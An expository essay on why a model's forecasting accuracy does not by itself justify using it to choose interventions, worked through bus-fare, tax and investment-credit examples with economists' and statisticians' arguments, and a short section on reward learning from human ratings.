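# Predictive accuracy versus structural invariance in models used for intervention

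## Predicting behaviour and choosing an action are different tasks

A behavioural model is one or more equations or a computer program that relates what people do to their circumstances. Central banks use such models to study spending and hiring, transport planners to forecast ridership, and technology firms to predict what a customer will click. Some users only want to know what people will do if nothing changes, while others want to know how people will respond if they change something, such as a price, a tax or a rule. Economists have long argued over whether a model's success at forecasting is any reason to trust it as a guide to action. Computer scientists now face the same question, partly because some of them build machines that learn from people's behaviour and then act on those same people.

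Predictive accuracy, or fit, is how closely a model's forecasts match new data produced under the same conditions as the data used to build it. An intervention is an action that sets a variable or changes a rule from outside, as opposed to observing it. *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey, 2019) illustrates the difference with hotels. A hotel chain can estimate how full its competitors are from their posted prices, because hotels raise prices as they fill up. But the chain may instead want to know what would happen if it raised its own prices by 5% under all conditions. Price and occupancy rise together in the same data, but it would be wrong to infer that raising prices attracts more guests.

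Some decisions require only a forecast. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Everyone knows what an umbrella does in the rain, so a good rain forecast settles the matter. When the effect of an action is unknown, the planner has to estimate that effect too. Let Y(0) be what a person will do if left alone and Y(1) be what the same person will do if the planner acts. An ordinary forecast estimates Y(0), but the benefit of acting is Y(1) − Y(0), and nobody ever observes both for the same person at the same time. For example, a city with a limited stock of free bus passes could send them to the residents least likely to ride, but many of those residents may be people who would drive even if the bus were free.

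Predicting an outcome and choosing an action can require different measurements as well as different formulas. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) proves that, in a simplified model where all variables are yes-or-no, the best measurement for predicting an outcome is almost never the best one for improving it. *From algorithms to action* (2022) argues that an accurate forecast of how patients will fare may not help a doctor choose a treatment, and that larger datasets and more flexible algorithms do not solve this problem.

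### One fare, three models

Suppose a city charges 2 for a bus ride and 60% of its commuters take the bus. The mayor is considering lowering the fare to 1. Three analysts each build a model from several years of ridership records, all collected while the fare was 2.

One analyst assumes a constant share: 60% of commuters ride, whatever the fare. The other two use a logit model, a standard formula for choices between two options. It works with odds, meaning the share *s* who ride divided by the share who do not, and it makes the logarithm of the odds fall in a straight line as the fare rises:

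ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a* − *b* × fare

Here *a* stands for the general appeal of the bus and *b* for sensitivity to price. At a 60% share the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and ln 1.5 is 0.405. To reproduce the records, the analyst who sets *b* at 0.5 must set *a* at 0.405 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.405, and the analyst who sets *b* at 1 needs *a* = 2.405. Each analyst forecasts ridership at a fare of 1 by putting that fare into the formula and converting the resulting odds to a share, which is odds/(1 + odds).

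| Model | Share at fare 2 | Log-odds at fare 1 | Odds at fare 1 | Share at fare 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | 60% | 0.405 | 1.50 | 60% |
| Logit, *b* = 0.5 | 60% | 1.405 − 0.5 = 0.905 | 2.47 | 71% |
| Logit, *b* = 1 | 60% | 2.405 − 1 = 1.405 | 4.08 | 80% |

The disagreement matters for the mayor's budget. The city now collects 1,200 a day in fares for every 1,000 commuters. If *b* is 0.5, the fare cut brings in 112 new riders and costs 488 in revenue, or about 4.40 per new rider. If *b* is 1, it brings in 203 and costs 397, a little under 2 per new rider. If the constant share is right, the city loses 600 and gains no riders. A mayor willing to pay 3 for each additional rider should cut the fare if *b* is 1, but not in the other two cases.

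The records do not distinguish among the three models. Every pair of numbers satisfying *a* − 2*b* = 0.405 reproduces the records exactly, and the constant share is the pair with *b* = 0. Another ten years of data at the same fare would make the 60% estimate more precise but add no information about *b*. Testing the models on held-back records, the usual check in machine learning, would not help either, because the fare was also 2 on those days and all three models would tie. Economists would say that *b* is not identified in the mayor's records, meaning that an analyst could not learn it even from unlimited data of the same kind.

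Changes in the fare would help only if they happened for reasons unrelated to demand. If the city had raised fares whenever its buses were crowded, the analysts would have the same problem as the hotel chain. Thorpe (2026), in *Free fares boost public transport ridership in Australia*, reports that passenger numbers surged in the state of Victoria under a temporary free-travel scheme. The state was to follow the scheme with half-price fares for the rest of 2026 as part of its response to rising fuel prices. Higher petrol prices alone push drivers onto trains, so the surge combines the effects of the fare and the fuel price.

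A common remedy is to use only price changes that have an outside cause, such as a rise in the seller's costs unrelated to customers' demand. This discards much of the information in the data. Athey points out that a model estimated this way often predicts held-out data worse than a plain regression does, and that economists accept the loss of accuracy in order to learn what a price change does. Ranking models by fit can therefore favour the one that is less useful for setting prices.

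### A week's discount and a permanent cut

Suppose now that the city has tried a fare of 1 for one week, on dates drawn at random. The analysts now have variation in the fare, but they still may not know what a permanent fare of 1 would do, because people plan around how long they expect a fare to last.

Suppose a commuter owns a car that costs her 1 a day to keep, whether or not she drives it. Driving to work costs another 1.50 in fuel and parking. She finds the bus slow and would pay 0.80 a day to avoid it. In the discount week, she compares 1.80 for the bus (the fare of 1 plus the nuisance) with 1.50 for driving, since she pays to keep the car either way, so she drives. If the city cuts the fare to 1 for good, she can sell the car. She then compares 1.80 for the bus with 2.50 for keeping and driving the car, so she sells it and rides the bus. Her dislike of the bus and the fare on the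 day are the same in both cases. Only her view of next month's fare differs. She would ride at any fare below 1.70 if the discount were lasting, but only at a fare below 0.70 if it were brief.

Evidence from real buses is consistent with this account, although none of it isolates the mechanism. In *The Demand for Local Bus Services in England*, Dargay and Hanly (2002) used annual records from 46 English counties between 1987 and 1996 to estimate the fare elasticity, the percentage change in journeys for each 1% change in fare. Their estimates were about −0.4 in the short run and −0.9 in the long run. By coincidence, the two logit models have elasticities of −0.4 and −0.8 at a fare of 2, so the mayor's uncertainty about *b* is about as wide as the gap between the early and eventual responses to a fare change. But Dargay and Hanly compared early and late responses to the same fare changes,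 not responses to fares that people expected to last and fares they expected to end. Habits that change slowly could produce the same result even if passengers did no planning.

Germany made public transport almost free for three months in 2022. In *Mode choice inertia and shock*, Guajardo Ortega and Link (2025) followed 276 people by GPS before and during the price cut and found that the car was the only means of travel with significant inertia, meaning that drivers were less likely than others to switch. People may be unwilling to get rid of a car for a price cut that lasts one summer, but habit could also explain the result. People's response to a policy may also depend on what they know about it. *The Impact of Fare Reductions on Public Transportation Use* (2025) estimates that use rose by 39% in the year after several municipalities around Barcelona lowered fares. It also examines a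 later announcement about how the cut would be financed, to test whether the policy's visibility had affected the response.

A temporary change can produce a larger response than a lasting one. Shoppers stock up during a sale, so an analyst who treats their purchases as the response to a lasting price cut will expect too much. Hendel and Nevo's *Measuring the Implications of Sales and Consumer Inventory Behavior* (2005) estimates from two years of household purchase records that methods which ignore stockpiling overstate consumers' sensitivity to a product's own price by 30%. Bus rides can't be stored, but a family can bring forward a day out to travel while fares are low. The effect can be far larger for firms. In Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), an illustrative calculation finds that a tax credit on new equipment raises investment about seven times as much if firms expect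 it to vanish as if they expect it to last, because they hurry to buy before it ends. An analyst who uses a temporary change to predict the response to a lasting one will therefore predict too little if people respond mainly by making a lasting commitment, like selling a car, and too much if they respond mainly by moving a purchase from one date to another.

### Three sources of failure

The bus example contains two distinct reasons why a well-fitting model may mislead the mayor, and there is one more to add.

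The problem with the single fare is missing variation. The records include no other fare for comparison, so they cannot show how commuters respond to a fare change. The forecast can therefore fail even if nothing about the commuters changes. Data from an experiment, or from a fare change with an outside cause, can fix this.

A one-week discount does not show how commuters would respond to a lasting one, because their expectations about the future differ. A commuter's preferences are the same in both cases, but these expectations lead her to behave differently at the same fare. More one-week experiments would only measure the response to one-week discounts more precisely. The analyst needs either a trial that people believe will last or a model of how they plan.

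A policy can change people's tastes. A driver who tries the bus during a cheap summer may find that she likes reading on the way to work, and her dislike of 0.80 may shrink to 0.30. One sign of such a change is that people keep some of their new behaviour after the fare goes back up. According to Open Forum's *Hear your train a comin’*, the share of German travellers who regularly used public transport rose from 29% to 38% with the cheap ticket and settled at 32% afterwards. The lasting three-point increase might reflect a new liking for trains, but it might equally reflect people learning that the service was better than they had thought. Ridership figures alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

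### Terms for what stays fixed

A policy here is the rule that whoever intervenes follows, whether that is a government, a firm or an AI system. A counterfactual is what would happen, or would have happened, under a policy other than the one observed. The remaining terms describe what an analyst hopes will stay the same when the policy changes.

A decision rule specifies what a person will choose in given circumstances. "Ride if the fare is below 0.70" is the car owner's decision rule during a brief discount. A structural parameter is a quantity, such as a taste or a technology, that the analyst assumes will stay the same under the policies being compared. In the example, the structural parameter is her dislike of the bus, worth 0.80 a day, and an analyst can use it to work out both of her decision rules. A reduced-form relation is an estimated relation between outcomes and conditions that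 does not separate the structural parameters behind it. A curve drawn through ridership at different fares is a reduced-form relation because its slope combines the effects of dislike of the bus, the cost of cars and beliefs about future fares.

Athey cites Daniel McFadden's work on transport in the early 1970s as a classic attempt to infer structural parameters from behaviour. An economist who assumes that travellers choose whatever gives them the most utility can estimate how much they care about price and other features of a journey, and then calculate how many would use a rail line that does not yet exist. The calculation depends on the assumption that those tastes will stay the same once the line opens.

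A parameter is invariant if it stays the same under a stated set of interventions, so a claim of invariance that doesn't list the interventions is incomplete. Dargay and Hanly found that the short-run fare elasticity ranged from about −0.1 at the lowest fares in their data to −0.8 at the highest. A planner could reasonably treat it as fixed for a change of a few pence, but doing so for a doubling would cause large errors. Similarly, the car owner's 0.80 may hold under any change in fares but not if a new bus lane halves her journey time. Calling a parameter structural records an assumption but is not evidence for it.

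### How a machine infers what people want

A reward function is a numerical score over outcomes or actions, meant to represent what a person wants. Economists call much the same thing a utility function. A reward learner is a system that infers a reward function from human behaviour or feedback and acts to increase the score. Because nobody can observe wants directly, the learner needs a human model, which is an assumed link between a person's reward function and the behaviour the learner observes. Athey notes that inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers rewards from observed behaviour, resembles economists' estimation of structural parameters, although the two literatures have developed mostly separately.

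A designer can infer how much a person values each option from her choices, but only by assuming how consistently she picks what she prefers. Suppose a travel assistant records that a passenger takes the bus on 80% of days and a taxi on the rest. The odds of her taking the bus are 4 to 1, and their logarithm is 1.39. A simple model of her choices is again the logit, in which the log-odds equal the difference in reward between the options multiplied by a number *c*, which measures her consistency. The bus is worth 1.39 more to her than the taxi if the designer assumes that *c* is 1, but only 0.69 more if the designer assumes that *c* is 2. Both assumptions predict that she takes the bus on 80% of days. Now suppose the bus is running late, which lowers its reward by 1 on the same scale. An assistant built on the first assumption will let her wait, and one built on the second will call a taxi.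 The designer cannot determine *c* from the records of her past trips, just as *b* could not be determined from the mayor's records.

Learning from ratings follows the same steps. Designers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then fit a score that gives the preferred answers higher numbers, and adjust the system until its answers score well. The human model is the assumption that raters pick the answer that serves them best, apart from random slips. If raters cannot check the facts and tend to favour the answer that sounds surer, a score that rewards a confident tone would predict new ratings very well, and a system trained to raise it would learn to sound confident. The ratings cannot reveal this error as long as confidence and correctness go together in the rated answers. The error appears when the system begins to produce one without the other.

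### Five positions

Researchers disagree about what a model needs before it may guide action, and five positions organise the dispute.

- Some judge a model by the accuracy of its predictions and do not ask whether its assumptions are realistic.
- Structural modellers want parameters that survive the change of policy under study, a demand that economists associate with the Lucas critique.
- Experimentalists trust the measured effects of actual interventions, and are wary of carrying them far from the conditions in which they measured them.
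- Students of performative prediction, meaning prediction that alters the outcome it concerns, want the model to include people's response to the forecast and to the decisions based on it.
- Others deny that tastes stay fixed, and want models in which a policy can change what people value.

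## The case for judging models by their predictions

Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1966; first published 1953) that the only relevant test of a theory is whether its predictions agree with experience. He answered complaints that economics assumes greedy, calculating people and perfect markets by pointing out that every theory leaves almost everything out. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would include the colour of each trader's eyes. Economists include costs and ignore eye colour, and they can justify that choice only by showing that costs improve the predictions. Friedman also put little trust in asking businessmen how they set prices, which he compared to asking eighty-year-olds why they have lived so long.

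Friedman thought economics should not only fit the data but also predict the consequences of any change in circumstances. He noted that every policy conclusion rests on a prediction about doing one thing rather than another. Supporters and opponents of a minimum wage, for example, both want workers to earn a living wage, but they disagree about how many people the law would put out of work. By Friedman's standard, the three models of the bus fare are not tied, because they make different, still untested predictions about a fare of 1.

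The mayor, however, has to decide before anyone can check the models' predictions. Friedman accepted that infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite body of evidence, and he thought the choice among them was partly arbitrary, with simplicity and fruitfulness as guides. The constant-share model is the simplest of the three bus models, but its simplicity is not evidence that commuters ignore prices.

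One of Friedman's own examples shows how hard it can be to choose a model. He expected that an economist could predict how a lasting cigarette tax would affect prices by treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors, meaning firms that sell identical products and cannot influence the price. The same assumption would have failed for price controls in the Second World War. Perfect competitors facing rising costs and a fixed price would have cut production, but the manufacturers increased it substantially, according to Friedman because they wanted to protect their brands and market shares. He added that economists would doubtless have foreseen the problem. But to foresee it they would have needed to know how cigarette firms compete, which is close to checking whether the assumptions are realistic. Friedman could answer that this knowledge comes from earlier successful predictions about branded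 goods. Even so, a good record under one policy was not enough to justify using the model for another.

### Accuracy as a check on explanations

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divides statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers assume a formula for how nature produced the data and estimate its parameters. Algorithmic modellers treat the mechanism as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts new cases well. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought this had seriously harmed the field. He argued that conclusions drawn from a fitted formula are about the formula, and are true of nature only if the formula imitates nature well. Rinaldo, Tibshirani and Wasserman (2019), in *Comment*, add that if the assumed formula is wrong, it is unclear what its parameters mean, so statisticians may do better to study predictive quantities instead.

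Many formulas can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman considers an analyst looking for the best equation that uses five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 candidates, and usually many of them fit within 1% of the best one but differ in which variables appear important. The choice of variables in the best-fitting equation may therefore be an accident of the sample.

Breiman's strongest example uses records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone would survive gives an error rate of 20.6%. A logistic regression, the logit model from the bus example with more variables, used 19 measurements and was wrong 17.4% of the time. Its coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered most, but a regression using only those two was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than predicting that everyone would survive. A random forest, which takes a vote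 among many decision trees, had an error rate of 12.3% and identified variables 12 and 17 as the most important. Either of these alone gave an error rate of 14.3%. Breiman concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data.

The example is good evidence that the regression misjudged which measurements help predict survival, but much weaker evidence about treatment. Variables 12 and 17 are so highly correlated that either can replace the other as a predictor, and a doctor can't tell from the forest's accuracy whether changing either one would save a patient.

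Prediction can also expose explanations that nobody has properly tested. *Putting Psychology to the Test* observes that bridges fall down when engineers miscalculate, whereas psychologists can misinterpret their standard statistical tests for years without noticing from their data. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) reports a search of 1,072 papers in two leading information systems journals. Only 52 were empirical papers with predictive claims, and only seven of those built or tested predictive models properly. She also gives examples from ecology, economics and epidemiology in which researchers treated a close fit to old data as proof that a model could predict new data.

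### How a false model can predict better

Shmueli supports the testing of explanations by prediction, but she also shows why the most accurate model need not be the true one. The average squared error of a forecast has three parts:

expected squared error = noise + squared bias + variance

Prediction error comes from noise, bias and variance. Noise is the variation that would remain even if the analyst knew the correct formula and its exact parameters. Bias is the error from using the wrong formula. Variance is the error from estimating the parameters on a limited sample, since a different sample would have produced different estimates. An analyst who wants an explanation tries to eliminate bias, while a forecaster tries to minimize the total error and will accept some bias if that reduces variance by more.

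Shmueli's appendix works through a case with two variables, and it is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that the true relation is

*y* = *b*₁*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + noise

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are uncorrelated, and both variables and the noise have an average of zero and a variance of 1. An analyst has 50 observations. Leaving out *x*₂ adds a squared bias of 0.1² × 1 = 0.01. Keeping it means estimating one more coefficient, which adds a variance of about 1/50 = 0.02. The false model therefore predicts better.

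| Observations | Model | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | True (*x*₁ and *x*₂) | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | 1.040 |
| 50 | False (*x*₁ only) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 1.030 |
| 200 | True (*x*₁ and *x*₂) | 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 1.010 |
| 200 | False (*x*₁ only) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.015 |

The false model implies that changing *x*₂ does nothing, but if the true equation describes cause and effect, raising *x*₂ by 5 would raise *y* by 0.5. With 200 observations, the true model also predicts better. The two models predict equally well at about 100 observations, where the error added by estimating the extra coefficient, 1/*n*, equals the 0.01 of error from bias. More generally, Shmueli shows that leaving variables out tends to improve forecasts when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the omitted effects are weak or the variables are highly correlated.

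A planner with 50 observations should not necessarily use the true model. That model's estimate of the effect of *x*₂ has a standard error of about 0.14, larger than the effect itself, and would have the wrong sign in roughly one sample in four. Guessing zero is more accurate on average, with a squared error of 0.01 against 0.02. The planner goes wrong only by treating the absence of *x*₂ from the winning model as evidence that *x*₂ has no effect. A larger sample solves this problem but not the mayor's.

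Some differences between the two kinds of model remain however much data there is. Shmueli compares studies of eBay auctions in which researchers correctly chose different variables for different purposes. Economists who wanted to know what determined the price in 461 coin auctions left out the number of bids, because bidders' own choices determine it. Forecasters who predict the final price during an auction include the number of bids so far, because it is informative.

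### Decisions that need only a forecast

The strongest practical argument for this position is that some decisions don't require a causal estimate. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast the umbrella decision with that of a policymaker in a drought who is considering paying for a rain dance, and who needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Let *A* be the action, *Y* the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The benefit of a little more of the action is

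dπ/d*A* = ∂π/∂*A* + (∂π/∂*Y*) × (∂*Y*/∂*A*)

The first term is the direct benefit of the action at a given outcome, and calculating it requires a forecast of *Y*. The second is the benefit from changing the outcome, which requires a causal estimate. The second term is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, and the first is zero for a rain dance, which is useful only if it brings rain. Both terms are nonzero for the mayor's fare cut. The records show how many existing riders would pay less, but the number of new riders depends on *b*.

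A forecast is therefore enough if the action does not alter the relation the model predicts and the planner knows what each action is worth under each outcome. The city could safely use its 60% estimate to decide how many ticket inspectors to hire when the fare is 2, as long as inspections don't deter anyone from riding. Using it to decide how many buses to run is riskier, because shorter waits might attract more riders.

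Kleinberg and colleagues apply the idea to hip and knee replacements for older Americans. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who will die soon afterwards. They took 98,090 patients who had a replacement in 2010, fitted a model to two-thirds of them using 3,305 variables from earlier medical claims, and tested it on the rest. Of all patients, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% whom the model ranked as riskiest, the figure was 56% in the paper's text but 43.5% in its table. In a simulation, giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to eligible patients at lower risk avoided 10,512 futile operations a year and redirected $158 million. This reallocation also postponed surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived.

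The study excludes deaths in the first month because surgery may have caused them, which would make the outcome depend on the action. Its conclusions still depend on the assumptions that surgery doesn't affect later survival and that riskier patients don't benefit more from a new joint. Some indirect evidence supports the second assumption, since doctor visits and injections for joint pain did not vary significantly with predicted risk.

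Bail decisions are more difficult, because no one can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimate that an algorithm could reduce both crime and the share of jail inmates who are African-American or Hispanic. They caution that such gains depend on a clear link between predictions and decisions, a full account of the payoffs and unbiased estimates of what would have happened under other decisions. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculate the social return on predictive algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. In every case they find an infinite return on public money, meaning that the algorithm produces benefits at no net cost to the government. They present this as a reason for more research and careful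 evaluation, not necessarily for expanding these programmes.

### Prediction under new conditions

Breiman acknowledged that the theory behind algorithmic modelling makes one assumption, that all the data are independent draws from the same distribution. The statistician David Cox objected in a published comment that many important predictions concern quite different conditions, such as how many cancers the United States would avoid by reducing medical X-rays by 10%. Breiman agreed, and wrote that in such cases it is reasonable to build a model from whatever data exist, together with common sense and knowledge of the subject. Another commentator, Bruce Hoadley, warned from his experience of credit scoring that accuracy on a test sample doesn't guarantee accuracy later. Breiman agreed again and recommended using data from the new conditions, which is the idea behind retraining, but a planner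 considering an untried policy has no such data.

In *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, Navarro describes how she and a colleague asked people to rate the similarity of nine items that combined three shapes with three colours. A map with four dimensions was the simplest one that adequately accounted for the ratings. But when people had to sort the same items into categories, models based on that map performed very badly. People were attending to single features, such as whether an item was a circle, and the map had no separate dimension for each feature. The models needed a representation with six yes-or-no features instead. Better statistics on the original ratings would not have revealed the problem, because the task had changed.

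Navarro still values prediction, but of a more demanding kind. She admires the Rescorla-Wagner model, a theory of how animals learn to associate events, mainly because it predicted effects that new kinds of experiment later revealed. This kind of prediction is closer to Friedman's standard than to a test on held-back data.

Some enthusiasts argue that a good enough predictive model makes causal theory unnecessary, since it contains every relation among the variables. *Are predictive models enough?*, a blog post from April 2026, replies that the analyst must still decide which variables to hold fixed. It gives the example of a study of whether certain industrial chemicals cause heart disease, in which the researchers adjusted for blood pressure, cholesterol, blood glucose and weight. The chemicals might plausibly do harm through any of these, so adjusting for them can remove part of the effect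 the study was meant to measure, even if doing so improves the model's predictions. In a randomised experiment, by contrast, an analyst can estimate the average effect without an accurate model of the outcome.

Other writers have tried to combine the two aims. Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions and wants researchers to report both. If a flexible algorithm predicts far better than the leading theory, the gap suggests the theory is missing something. *Breiman's two cultures* (2021) argues that his division overlooks a third kind of model, built from a scientific account of the mechanism, which analysts can combine with flexible algorithms. Such a hybrid gives a planner some reason to trust forecasts outside the range of the data, provided the mechanism stays the same when the policy changes.

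## The case for parameters that survive a change of policy

A forecast for an untried policy depends on something staying the same when the policy changes, and structural modellers try to say what that is before they forecast. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch called a relation autonomous if it would continue to hold when other parts of the economy changed. Juselius recounts in *Haavelmo's Probability Approach and the Cointegrated VAR* (2012) how Haavelmo, Frisch's former assistant, carried the idea into mainstream econometrics, where economists now more often call it structural invariance.

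### Autonomy

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, explained autonomy with a car. A driver who runs speed tests on a flat, dry road can chart the car's top speed at each throttle position. The chart may be very accurate, and it is all she needs to drive at a chosen speed on that road. But it doesn't show how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as any working part wears out or is replaced. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold when parts change, so an engineer could use them to work out the speed of a modified car.

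Haavelmo defined a structure as a complete set of equations for people's behaviour, the available technology and the legal limits on what people may do. A relation, such as a particular demand curve, is more autonomous the larger the share of an economy's conceivable structures that contain it. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on which changes the economist has in mind. The throttle chart, for example, still holds when the driver changes but not when the engine does. Any set of relations might also follow from a more basic set, so an economist can never be sure of having found the most basic one.

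Suppose an economist writes one equation each for households, firms and banks. She can solve them together so that each outcome depends only on conditions outside the system, and the solved equations will describe the data just as well as the originals. If a reform then changes how banks behave, the original equations for households and firms still hold, but in general all the solved equations change. Haavelmo called a relation that combines several others confluent. Such a relation is usually less autonomous than the relations it combines, and never more autonomous.

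His example of interest rates shows how badly a confluent relation can mislead. When banks charge less than the normal rate, which is the rate that would balance saving and borrowing, they lend more than households save, and prices rise. Suppose each point below the normal rate produces two units of excess lending, and each unit raises prices by 0.5%. Suppose also that banks protect their reserves by raising the interest rate by a quarter of a point for every unit of excess lending, and lowering it by the same amount for every unit of shortfall.

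| Bank rate minus normal rate | Excess lending | Change in prices | Banks' change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | +1% | +0.50 |
| −0.5 | 1 | +0.5% | +0.25 |
| +0.5 | −1 | −0.5% | −0.25 |
| +1 | −2 | −1% | −0.50 |

A statistician with these records would find that prices rise by 2% for every one-point rise in the interest rate, with no error. If a government relied on this relation and ordered the banks to cut the rate by one point to stop inflation, inflation would instead rise by a point, provided the normal rate stayed the same. The relation holds only while the banks follow their own rule, and the government's order would replace that rule.

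Researchers cannot tell from fit which equation to use. In another of Haavelmo's examples, prices, incomes and the cost of living all happen to follow regular paths over time. An equation that looks like a demand curve but has the wrong coefficients may then fit the records better than an approximation to the true demand curve would, but it stops fitting once any of those paths changes. Haavelmo concluded that no formal method can identify the autonomous relations, and he called finding them an art that requires factual knowledge and intuition.

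A long record of stability doesn't establish a relation's autonomy, which depends on how the relation would fare under changes that might never have happened. It may have lasted only because the changes that would break it didn't occur. Hoover and Juselius, in *Experiments, Passive Observation and Scenario Analysis*, add that an important cause may not vary in the data, like the bus fare that stayed at 2.

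### How much structure a decision needs

Policymakers can't know every autonomous relation in an economy, and they don't need to. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, credits Jacob Marschak with the clearest early statement of the case for structural models. Marschak argued in 1953 that the parameters an economist must know depend on the decision being made.

If a government has levied a tax before, an economist can look up what happened, after allowing for other changes in the economy. Marschak was interested in a tax that nobody had tried. Suppose that buyers purchase 120 − 10 × (the price they pay) units of a good, and that producers supply 10 × (the price they receive). Without a tax the price is 6 and sales are 60. A 50% tax means that buyers pay 1.5 times what producers receive, so the market clears when

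120 − 15 × producer price = 10 × producer price

Producers then receive 4.80, buyers pay 7.20 and sales fall to 48. An economist who knew only the demand curve and assumed that producers would still receive 6 would expect buyers to pay 9 and sales to fall to 30.

The economist can estimate both curves from records that contain no tax. Bad harvests reduce supply, which shows how buyers respond to higher prices. Changes in buyers' incomes shift demand, which shows how producers respond. But the forecast also requires an assumption that connects the new policy to past experience. Marschak assumed that buyers respond to a price raised by a tax just as they respond to a price that is high for any other reason. That assumption would fail if, say, buyers could avoid the tax by shopping across a border.

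Other decisions require less information. An economist needs the demand curve but not the supply curve to find out how consumers would fare under a price set from outside. For some decisions, the ratio of two parameters is enough.

Heckman points out two limits to the argument. Marschak assumed that the curves were straight lines, so a few observations determined them everywhere. If demand is curved and the price has never been above 6.50, the records contain no evidence about demand at 7.20. The method also can't predict the effects of a policy that introduces a kind of uncertainty people have never faced. If taxes have always been predictable, past purchases don't show how people would plan around a tax that might change at random.

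### Why coefficients shift with the policy

Marschak's buyers respond to today's price. Many choices, such as buying a house or building a factory, depend more on people's expectations, which depend partly on government policy. Lucas made this dependence on policy the basis of his attack on the large forecasting models of the early 1970s.

Lucas considered the econometric models' forecasts a success and expected them to improve. But he claimed that the features that make a model good at short-term forecasting have nothing to do with its value for comparing policies. Even an economist who knew the exact coefficients that held before a policy change could misjudge its effects, because the correct coefficients would be different afterwards.

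The models' users had assumed that the economy follows a fixed equation:

next state = F(current state, policy, θ, random shocks)

If the coefficients, θ, never change, accurate short-term forecasts are a reason to trust long-term simulations, since both depend on the same equation. Lucas pointed out that forecasters did not behave as if θ were fixed. They made little use of data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and adjusted the constants after a run of errors in one direction. These habits improved their forecasts, which makes sense if θ drifts.

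A model whose parameters θ drift can track the economy closely from quarter to quarter and still be useless for judging what a policy would do over decades. Suppose a coefficient changes by a random amount each quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A forecaster who knows its present value will be off by about 0.01 next quarter but by about 0.1 after 100 quarters, and the uncertainty grows without limit.

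Lucas thought that better equations would not stop the coefficients from drifting, because part of the drift had a systematic cause. The equations describe the decision rules of households and firms, and these rules are the best available to them given their circumstances. Choosing the best rule for saving or investing requires some view of future incomes, prices and taxes, and a sensible view takes account of how the government behaves. When the government adopts a new policy rule, people revise their expectations, their best decision rules change, and so do the coefficients.

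In a simple example, a consumer spends a constant share of what she takes to be her lasting income. Her actual income also has one-off ups and downs, and she can't observe the two parts separately. The economist John Muth showed that, under certain assumptions, her best estimate of her future income is an average of her past incomes that gives less weight to each earlier year. If the yearly changes in lasting income have the same variance as the one-off part, the latest year gets a weight of 0.62.

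Now suppose the government announces that it will give or take a random amount each year, averaging zero, which quadruples the variance of the one-off part of her income. A good year is now weaker evidence of lasting prosperity, so the best weight on the latest year falls to 0.39. Her tastes haven't changed, but an economist who keeps using the old equation will overestimate how closely her spending follows her income, however well the equation fitted before. Someone who knows how she forms her estimate could instead calculate the new weight in advance.

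### An investment tax credit

A tax credit for new equipment lets firms deduct part of its price from their tax bill. Governments may offer one in a recession to persuade firms to buy sooner. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effects of such credits by assuming that firms expect every tax change to be permanent. When Lucas dropped this assumption, he found a sevenfold difference between the effects of a temporary and a permanent credit.

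A firm that buys a machine and uses it for a year has to finance the purchase, but still owns a slightly worn machine at the end. He assumed that the worn machine is worth as much as the equivalent amount of new equipment, after any credit then on offer. Let *r* be the cost of capital and *d* the fraction of the machine that wears out each year. The cost of a year's use is then

(1 + *r*) × price now − (1 − *d*) × expected price next year

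With *r* = 0.14, *d* = 0.15 and a machine priced at 100, the cost without a credit is 114 − 85 = 29. A permanent 10% credit lowers both this year's and next year's price to 90, so the cost falls only to 26.10. A 10% credit that is sure to vanish next year lowers only this year's price. The firm buys at 90 and a year later owns a machine worth 85, so the cost falls to 102.60 − 85 = 17.60.

Firms that have seen credits come and go will also think about the next one. Let *q* be the chance that an absent credit is introduced next year, and *p* the chance that a present one continues. When there is no credit, a high *q* makes it expensive to buy now, because a new credit would reduce the value of the machine. The effect of switching the credit on, relative to the effect of a permanent credit, is

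[1 + *r* + (*q* − *p*)(1 − *d*)] / (*r* + *d*)

| What firms expect | *q* | *p* | Cost, credit off | Cost, credit on | Fall in cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent once introduced | 0 | 1 | 29.00 | 26.10 | 2.90 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 0.2 | 0 | 30.70 | 17.60 | 13.10 | 4.5 |
| Off and on in alternate years | 1 | 0 | 37.50 | 17.60 | 19.90 | 6.9 |

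The desired stock of equipment rises in proportion to the fall in cost because Lucas assumed that demand for the firms' product is linear. His figure of about seven comes from the last row. It overstates what a government would gain by introducing such a scheme, since nearly half of the fall in cost comes from firms holding back in the years without a credit. The cost in a credit year is 11.40 lower than it would be if there were never a credit, a fall about four times the effect of a permanent credit.

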